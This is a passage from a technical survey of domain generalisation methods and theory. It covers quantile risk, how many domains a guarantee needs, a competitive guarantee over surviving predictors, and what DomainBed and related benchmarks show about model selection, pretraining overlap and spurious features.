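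As $\alpha$ approaches 1, $z_\alpha$ grows without limit and the predictor's risks must be equal across domains, as in REx. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the algorithm then recovers the causal coefficients if the target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise, the loss is squared error, the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain, and the domains vary enough to rule out every other solution. Unlike Krueger and colleagues' theorem, this result does not require particular interventions on each input. Like REx, the method can fail if the target is noisier in some domains than in others.

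They also tested it on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs in which each automatic camera is a domain. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
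| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

As the theory predicts, $\alpha=0.9$ has the lowest 90% quantile and $\alpha=0.99$ the lowest maximum. But $\alpha=0.9$ also has a lower median than $\alpha=0.5$, and all three versions have a lower mean than ERM, which is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras are harder than the training ones and so do not come from the same distribution. Another possibility is that the method regularises the network in a useful way that has little to do with quantiles.

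On a second dataset, with about 44,000 test domains of molecules, ERM had the lowest mean risk, at 0.051, compared with 0.053 for the version with $\alpha=0.99$. The quantile method reduced the highest risk from 16.04 to 7.16. These domains contain fewer than four molecules on average, so the highest risk may reflect a few difficult molecules more than a difficult kind of domain.

### What a few domains can support

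Many datasets have only four or so domains, and simple arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from them. Suppose a developer tests a finished predictor on $m$ domains that played no part in training. If the next domain comes from the same distribution, each of the $m+1$ domains is equally likely to have the highest risk, ignoring ties. The chance that the new domain is worse than all the held-out ones is therefore

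$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

With four held-out domains, this is 20%. Getting it down to 5% takes 19 domains, and 1% takes 99. More patients from the same four hospitals would make the four risk estimates more precise but leave the 20% unchanged.

The figure is an average over every sample of four domains the developer might have drawn, and a particular sample can be misleading. There is a 66% chance ($0.9^4$) that all four come from the 90% of domains where the predictor does best. If so, at least one domain in ten is worse than any the developer has seen. It takes 29 held-out domains to reduce the chance from 66% to below 5%.

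The calculation does not apply to the domains used for training, because the developer chose the predictor for its low risk on them. With four training domains, a reported 95% quantile comes largely from the assumed shape of the curve. Eastwood and colleagues say that with few domains $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the predictor is, but its interpretation is less precise.

This also depends on the domains being independent draws, which Eastwood and colleagues concede is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. To make it more nearly true, they propose training on data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and then using the model in all American hospitals. Random selection makes the chosen hospitals representative of the others at that time, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will work in hospitals abroad or with equipment that arrives later.

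### How many training domains are enough

For a predictor chosen to fit the training domains, the number needed depends on how flexible the class of predictors is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds that assign label 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Linear classifiers with $p$ input features have a VC dimension of $p+1$.

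*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) defines a similar quantity for domains. Given an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\eta$, a class of predictors shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some predictor in the class has an error rate below $\tau-\eta$ on every domain in the first part and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

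In the cow example, let $\tau=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$. The shape classifier is good on both grass and beaches, the background classifier only on grass, and the sand classifier only on beaches. If the class also contains a classifier that is bad on both, the class shatters the two domains. Success on grass is then no evidence of success on beaches, because the class contains a classifier for every combination of good and bad performance on the two domains.

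Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest maximum error over the training domains, which is the group DRO objective. Suppose some predictor in the class has an error rate comfortably below $\tau-\eta$ on essentially every domain in the population. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which the learner's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{dom}}\log^2m+\log(1/\delta)}{m},$$

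where $d_{\mathrm{dom}}$ is the domain shattering dimension and $m$ the number of training domains. The proof treats each domain as a single data point. A predictor labels a domain 0 if its error there is low, 1 if its error is high, and leaves it unlabelled in between. The chosen predictor labels every training domain 0, and an extension of the classical argument then limits how many new domains it can label 1.

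This gives group DRO a guarantee outside the mixtures of its training domains, but only if all domains come from one distribution.

Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that $d_{\mathrm{dom}}$ is at most of the order of $d\log(1/\eta)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Any class learnable within one domain is therefore learnable across domains, under their assumption that a good predictor exists. Learning can take far fewer domains than this bound suggests, since $d_{\mathrm{dom}}$ is 1 if the domains are all similar enough. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no other learner could do much better in general.

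A developer cannot use the formula to work out how many hospitals to recruit, because its constant is unspecified. Setting the constant to 1 still gives a sense of scale. With $d_{\mathrm{dom}}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on the share of bad domains is then 0.05 for 1,000 training domains and 0.24 for 100. For four domains it is more than 1, which is uninformative because a share can never exceed 1.

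The margin also matters. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study predictors that return a set of possible labels, such as several diagnoses, and count a domain as a success or failure at a single threshold with no margin. With two or more input features, even linear predictors can then shatter any number of domains, so no number of training domains guarantees that success will carry over to new domains. They recover a guarantee by restricting the domains, for example to those where the inputs for each label are normally distributed with a covariance that varies between domains only in scale.

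#### A bound on the average

Other work bounds the average risk over new domains. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) gives a bound with terms that shrink as the numbers of domains and of examples per domain grow. The bound also has an extra term for model complexity, which implies a greater risk of overfitting than within one domain, so the best model for new domains should be simpler.

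Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, separate the uncertainty from having few examples per domain from the uncertainty from having few domains. The second part is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{K\,m}},$$

so it halves when the number of domains quadruples, and more examples per domain do not reduce it. Here $K$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the space of learned features. The constant $C$ limits how far any target domain can be from the average domain.

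This last condition reintroduces a perturbation set. Wang and colleagues require the average of $r^2$ to be at most $C$, where $r$ is the ratio of a target domain's density to the average domain's. This is equivalent to limiting Pearson's divergence to $(C-1)/2$, so their target domains lie in an f-divergence ball in the space of learned features rather than the original inputs. They also assume covariate shift.

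In their experiments on three image datasets, training on more domains usually reduced the gap between test and training error, except when the test images were photographs in one dataset or clip art in another. They had at most three real training domains, and made the largest set, of six, by mixing the visual styles of pairs of domains. The results therefore support the claim that the gap shrinks as domains are added, but hardly test how fast it shrinks.

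### Competing with the worst survivor

*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption that domains are drawn from a distribution. It is motivated by a diagnostic model that large research hospitals develop and small rural hospitals will use. An adversary may choose both the training hospitals and the new one. No learner can guarantee a low error rate on every possible domain, so the paper offers a comparative guarantee instead.

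Suppose some predictor in a known class has an error rate of at most $a$ on each of $k$ training domains. Choose a threshold $\beta$ above $a$, and discard every predictor whose error exceeds $\beta$ on any training domain. Call the set of survivors $\mathcal{B}$. The learner's predictor $\hat f$ must then satisfy

$$R_D(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{B}}R_D(f)+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every distribution } D,$$

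where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. Any survivor meets this condition automatically, so the learner only has to find one. The reasoning is that the training domains provide no grounds for preferring one survivor to another on an unknown domain.

The guarantee is stronger when the training domains rule out more classifiers. Suppose the class contains only the original background and shape classifiers, and $\beta=0.20$. If all the training pictures show grass, both classifiers survive, with error rates of 0.05 and 0.15. The guarantee for beaches is then an error rate of at most 0.60, the background classifier's error rate there. Adding one beach domain eliminates the background classifier and lowers the bound to 0.15. With a richer class, some surviving classifier may be wrong on every input that the training domains lack, in which case the guarantee for a domain made up of such inputs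 is an error rate of at most 1.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu regard this as appropriate, since the guarantee is weak exactly when the evidence is weak. But it doesn't help the developer choose among the survivors. With only grass pictures, the background classifier satisfies the guarantee as well as the shape classifier does. Kostin and colleagues also considered every model that fits the training domains, but they looked for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over those models, which can be better than picking any one of them. Their method needs a limit on the size of the shifts, while this guarantee does not.

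#### How many labelled examples it takes

If the class has VC dimension $d$, the total number of labelled examples needed in the hardest cases is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-a)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

or about $kd$ when the error thresholds and the failure probability $\delta$ are fixed. The proof uses a class in which every predictor but one fails on exactly one training domain. The learner has to test each domain thoroughly to find the predictors that fail there. A mistake is costly, because each wrong predictor disagrees with the right one on half of the inputs in the new domain.

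Finding a predictor that only needs to do well on the $k$ training domains is much easier and takes only about $k+d$ examples. Such a predictor may combine several members of the class, for example by majority vote, and it could do worse than every survivor on a new domain.

The requirement falls to about $d$ if the learner discards only predictors that fail on more than a small fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains, because the factor $k$ in the formula becomes $1/\gamma$. The learner can detect such predictors by sampling domains at random instead of testing them all.

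For a rough comparison, let $d=50$, $\beta=0.2$ and $a=0.1$, and ignore constants, logarithmic factors and the term for $\delta$. With 10,000 training domains, the strict version needs about 10 million examples and the version with $\gamma=0.01$ needs about 100,000. With 100 domains, both need about 100,000. The version with $\gamma$ therefore needs fewer examples only when there are many more than $1/\gamma$ domains, and few datasets have that many.

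Relaxing the rule also lets more predictors survive, which can weaken the guarantee. Suppose there are 99 grass domains and one beach domain. With $\gamma=0.01$, a predictor may fail on one of the 100, so the background classifier survives and the guarantee for beaches goes back from 0.15 to 0.60. The relaxed rule suits a developer who suspects that a few domains contain faulty data, but it is dangerous if a predictor fails on the only domain that resembles the place where people will use the model.

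In the hardest cases, labelled examples from the new domain do not reduce these requirements until there are about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them, which is enough to train on the new domain alone. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues found that eight examples helped considerably, but their learner was choosing among a handful of candidates rather than from an arbitrary class.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also combine the relaxed rule with a distribution over domains. If the training domains are drawn independently from that distribution, every survivor has an error rate only slightly above $\beta$ on all but a fraction of new domains. That fraction is $\gamma$ plus terms that shrink as the number of training domains grows. The total number of labelled examples can stay at about $d$, compared with about $kd$ for the method in the 2025 paper. However, the number of training domains still has to grow with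 the domain shattering dimension.

### What a user learns

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a diagnostic model can compare a stated perturbation set with its own circumstances. The guarantee might be that the error rate is at most 0.15 for any mixture of the patient groups in the training data. If the hospital uses a scanner that none of the training hospitals had, it knows that the guarantee does not apply. Some perturbation sets are harder to check, such as those defined by the condition that the target's mechanism is unchanged.

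A quantile guarantee might be that the error rate is at most 0.15 in 95% of hospitals. This is useful to a health ministry that plans to install the model everywhere, but a single hospital cannot tell from the guarantee whether it is in the other 5%. The excluded hospitals are the ones the chosen predictor handles worst, and they could all be small rural ones. A ministry that cares about small rural hospitals would have to check which hospitals have high error rates as well as how many do.

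The competitive guarantee applies to every hospital, but it does not give an error rate. A hospital would have to label some of its own scans to find out how badly the worst survivor does there. Unlabelled scans can help if the hospital assumes that at least one survivor works well on its patients. If that survivor has an error rate of 5% and no two survivors disagree on more than 3% of the scans, none of them can have an error rate above 8%. Without that assumption, agreement proves little, since all the survivors could rely on the same spurious feature.

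## What benchmark tests have shown

Most of the methods so far rely on an assumption about the test domain that the training data cannot confirm. A benchmark can partly check this assumption by hiding one of several known domains and measuring how well a model trained on the others does there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the best-known suite of such tests, because researchers had been comparing methods that used different networks, datasets and tuning (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

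### DomainBed and its first results

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. It hides each domain in turn and trains on the rest. For every method and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 models:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of the images from each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them.
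- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains, and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model that does best on images from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

The table shows average accuracy over the hidden domains with training-domain validation. The V-REx figures come from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which covers only the four datasets that need the least compute.

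| Dataset | Domains | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Three relations of colour to label | 52.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | Six angles | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections | 77.4% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | Four styles of picture | 67.5% | 66.9% | 66.6% | 66.7% |
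| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras in four places | 47.2% | 47.0% | 47.9% | |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 41.2% | 33.7% | 35.7% | |

None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat its average over the seven datasets by more than one percentage point under any of the model-selection methods. With training-domain validation, CORAL did best, averaging 67.2% compared with 67.0% for ERM. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the learned features across domains. V-REx did no better. It scored 0.1 points above ERM on PACS and 0.8 points below it on OfficeHome, and each average has a standard error of about half a point.

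ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. They credit a larger network, varied image alterations and careful tuning, and say other methods might also improve with these changes. They tested nine methods in 2020, and some later methods have beaten the ERM baseline.

### The reversed domain

The Colored MNIST figures near 52% are averages of three very different results. The probability that the colour mismatches the label differs between domains, so the difficulty depends on which domain DomainBed holds out for testing.

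| Probability of wrong colour in hidden domain | Average over the two training domains | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 73.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

In the first two rows, the reversed domain is one of the training domains. Colour then predicts the wrong label about half the time in the pooled data, so even ERM learns to use shape. Only the last row requires extrapolation, and all three methods rely on colour there and are correct a tenth of the time.

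V-REx almost certainly did the same. Its three accuracies average 52.1%, so if it had reached 60% in the reversed domain, it would have averaged 48% on the two easy ones, which is worse than guessing. Yet it had reached 68.7% in the reversed domain with settings tuned on test data.

### Model selection as a choice of set

The penalty weight $\beta$ in V-REx determines how large a shift the predictor guards against, so choosing $\beta$ amounts to choosing the perturbation set. Training-domain validation favours the smallest one. Let $f_\beta$ be the predictor that minimises the V-REx objective for a given $\beta$. With $\beta=0$ the objective is just the sum of the training risks, so by definition

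$$\sum_eR_e(f_0)\;\le\;\sum_eR_e(f_\beta)\qquad\text{for every }\beta\ge0.$$

Validation on fresh images from the training domains estimates the average training risk, which ERM minimises by construction. With enough data and exact training, no positive penalty can score better than ERM. The same argument applies to the radius of a ball or to $\gamma$ in anchor regression. In practice, a penalty can still improve the validation score by reducing overfitting, but validation then selects it for its benefit within the training domains. In Colored MNIST with the reversed domain hidden, validation picks a model that uses colour, because colour is a better predictor than digit shape in both training domains.

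Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem when there are only two training domains, because each trial then trains on one domain, where the variance of the risks is zero whatever $\beta$ is. It can also favour bad settings. If DomainBed holds out the 0.1 domain for testing, a model trained on the 0.2 domain learns to predict from colour and is right only 10% of the time in the 0.9 domain. A model trained on the 0.9 domain learns the opposite rule and is right 20% of the time in the 0.2 domain. Settings that leave the model guessing at random score 50%, so the procedure ranks them higher. This probably explains why ERM's accuracy on the 0.1 domain fell from 72.7% to 46.0% under this rule.

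With test-domain validation, IRM's accuracy in the reversed domain rose from 10.1% to 65.2%, group DRO's to 37.4% and ERM's to 30.0%. IRM's search had therefore produced a good predictor that training-domain validation did not select. But a developer who uses test-domain validation learns from the test data that colour is unreliable, and the method was supposed to work without assuming this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited test-domain validation to 20 measurements of test accuracy, one for each setting. Choosing one model out of 20 conveys at most 4.3 bits of information, but one bit is enough to indicate whether colour still predicts the label.

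Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. A developer can legitimately supply an assumption in advance about which features are unreliable, for example by recolouring the validation images at random. Colour then matches the label half the time and shape still matches it 75% of the time, so validation favours models that use shape. The developer has to suspect colour beforehand to do this, as they would to divide the images into groups by colour.

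Another option is to reserve whole domains for validation. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, checked how well accuracy on such domains tracked accuracy on the test domains. On their own version of Colored MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 depending on the method. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, there was essentially no correlation. A validation hospital is useful only if it differs from the training hospitals in much the same way as the hospital where the model will be used.

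### What one hidden domain measures

Testing on one hidden domain gives a single value of $R_e(f)$, while the worst-case objective is the maximum over all domains in $\mathcal{F}$. If the hidden domain belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, its risk is a lower bound on the worst-case risk. A high risk on that domain can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but a low risk isn't enough to establish robustness because the model may do worse on another domain in $\mathcal{F}$.

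DomainBed's headline figures are averages, so they are further from a worst case. ERM's 85.7% on PACS combines 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on art, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. A different model produced each of these four figures, so even the lowest is not one predictor's worst case. *DGSAM* (2025) also gives the standard deviation across hidden domains, which at least shows uneven performance. In newer results from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), IRM's average on PACS is 2.7 points below ERM's. The two differ by only 0.1 points on photographs, but IRM is 6 points behind on sketches.

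### Finding out why a method failed

A low score on a hidden domain has several possible causes, and different observations would point to each.

| Cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | Another available predictor scores better on the method's own objective, measured on fresh data from the training domains |
| Poor model selection | One of the trained models does well on the hidden domain, but validation rejects it |
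| Too few domains | More training domains of the same kind reduce the error, with the total number of images held fixed |
| Wrong perturbation set | A predictor's risk on the hidden domain exceeds its largest risk over the set |

In Colored MNIST, a network trained on grey images can serve as the other predictor in the first test. If the grey-image network has a lower V-REx objective than the network trained with V-REx, training failed to find the best solution. If its objective is higher, training worked and $\beta$ is too small. In the last test, the colour predictor does far worse in the reversed domain than on any mixture of the two original training domains, so, sampling error aside, the reversed domain cannot be such a mixture.

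The causes can also occur together. Krueger and colleagues found that only 4.4% of hyperparameter settings worked for V-REx on one hard version of Colored MNIST. At that rate, a search of 20 random settings would miss all the working ones 41% of the time. ERM has fewer hyperparameters to tune, so the same number of trials covers its options more thoroughly.

On the other datasets, model selection explains less. With test-domain validation on PACS, ERM scored 87.1% and IRM 84.6%, so IRM's search had not produced better models that validation failed to select. It is also possible that no predictor could do much better from the available images. A researcher can check this by also training on the hidden domain and measuring how much accuracy rises.

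Galstyan and colleagues locate the failure inside the network by treating it as a set of learned features followed by a simple classifier. They compare four error rates:

1. The model's error on the training domains.
2. The lowest error on the test domains that any simple classifier could achieve with the same features.
3. The error on the test domains of a single classifier fitted to the training and test domains together.
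4. The model's actual error on the test domains.

If the four errors were 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.40, most of the error would come from the last step, meaning that the features support a classifier that works in every domain but training produced a different one. On a version of Colored MNIST, the features separated the classes within each domain, and most of the error arose in the last two steps. For well-performing models on Camelyon17, the largest part of the error arose in the second step, because the features no longer separated healthy from cancerous tissue at a new hospital.

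On Camelyon17, better features helped far more than changing the training objective. ERM's error at the test hospital was 28.7% with a network trained from scratch and 7.7% with fixed features from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. With the same features, group DRO's error was 7.8% and IRM's was 8.1%. The two networks also had different designs, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

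### Stronger versions of ERM

Later methods beat DomainBed's ERM, mostly without specifying a perturbation set. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) notes that ensembles and weight averaging, which combine several models' predictions or parameters, generally outperform it. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tested how well ordinary training could perform if done with similar care. They trained until validation accuracy stopped improving, retrained with the validation images included, started from better pretrained weights, and averaged the network's parameters during training.

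On the five DomainBed datasets other than the two MNIST ones, ERM++ with a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier combination of methods and 64.2% for the earlier ERM baseline. Without parameter averaging, ERM++ fell to 65.9%. V-REx or group DRO could use most of the same improvements, so the result doesn't establish that average loss is the best objective. But it makes a gain of two or three points over the 2020 baseline weak evidence for a new objective.

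The starting weights mattered even more. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, averaged 65.3% accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet, 76.9% with CLIP's weights and 78.6% with weights from DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million unlabelled images. By comparison, the best and worst of DomainBed's nine original methods differed by only 1.7 points.

New objectives can still look better when the features are fixed. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a method that raised average accuracy by more than two points on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome when only the layers on top of a pretrained network were trained. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the hidden domain of PACS, the method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest PACS domain, so this comparison left little room for any method to outperform the others.

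### Pretraining that covers the test domain

A hidden domain may be missing from the labelled training data but covered in pretraining. DomainBed already had this problem in 2020, since it started from a network trained on ImageNet photographs and then tested it on photographs. Pretraining on web images extends the problem to other styles. Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each dataset and searched for copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found near-exact copies of about 9% of the images from PACS, 8% from OfficeHome and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from VLCS or TerraIncognita. Without any training on the task, CLIP scored 96.1% on PACS and 23.1% on TerraIncognita.

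Copies are only part of the explanation. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a CLIP-type model, before further training, matched each test image with the text of its correct label. This alignment predicted accuracy after training much better than the image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data did. The researchers removed images with very low alignment scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text, then divided the rest in two.

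| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood keeps the trained model close to the pretrained one. It beats ERM by at least 10 points on both halves, so the 2020 finding does not apply to models of this kind. Fine-tuning with ERM makes the pretrained model worse, apparently because training on the labelled domains erases useful features.

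Accuracy falls between the columns partly because poorly aligned images are harder. Even training on the test domain, shown in the last row, gives lower accuracy on them, so the gap from that row is a fairer measure. CLIPood is 6.3 points below it on well-aligned images and 18.7 points below it on poorly aligned ones. On the poorly aligned images of TerraIncognita, CLIPood scored 19.9%, while training on the test domain gave 83.2%. A high average on DomainBed can therefore reflect what a model learned in pretraining, and a hospital whose images look unlike anything on the web should not expect the same robustness.

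### Which benchmarks can reveal spurious features

IRM and REx aim to stop a model relying on features whose relation to the label changes, so a fair test of them must include such a change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain alters the images but probably not the relation between image and label. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise describes DomainBed, apart from Colored MNIST, as not focusing on spurious correlations. Krueger and colleagues would not expect a method that seeks only invariance to improve on ERM when the inputs alone change.

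A benchmark may change a spurious feature too little to penalise models that rely on it. Suppose colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 80% in the test domain, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in both. Predicting from colour is more accurate in both domains, so the benchmark rewards reliance on colour. Shape would be the better predictor in the test domain only if colour's agreement there fell below 75%.

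Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, test whether benchmarks penalise reliance on spurious features. They check whether, across many models, higher accuracy on the training domains goes with higher accuracy on the test domain, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If a benchmark penalises reliance on spurious features, the pattern should be weak or reversed, because such features raise training accuracy and lower test accuracy. They find a strong positive relation in most current benchmarks and conclude that these benchmarks cannot measure the benefit of removing spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the affected datasets include many from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite of more realistic tasks.

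A developer who expects only changes of style can still learn something from these datasets. The pattern might also mean that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They searched widely used test sets for groups of examples where the pattern fails, and found coherent groups that the overall average had concealed. Because the method looks for such groups, finding some is weaker evidence than a failure on a group chosen in advance.

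Stronger shifts favour the specialised methods, though not always by much. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious features to clinical data. The specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the feature was so predictive that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance when its relation to the label reversed. Even then, the specialised methods did much worse than ERM did without the added feature.
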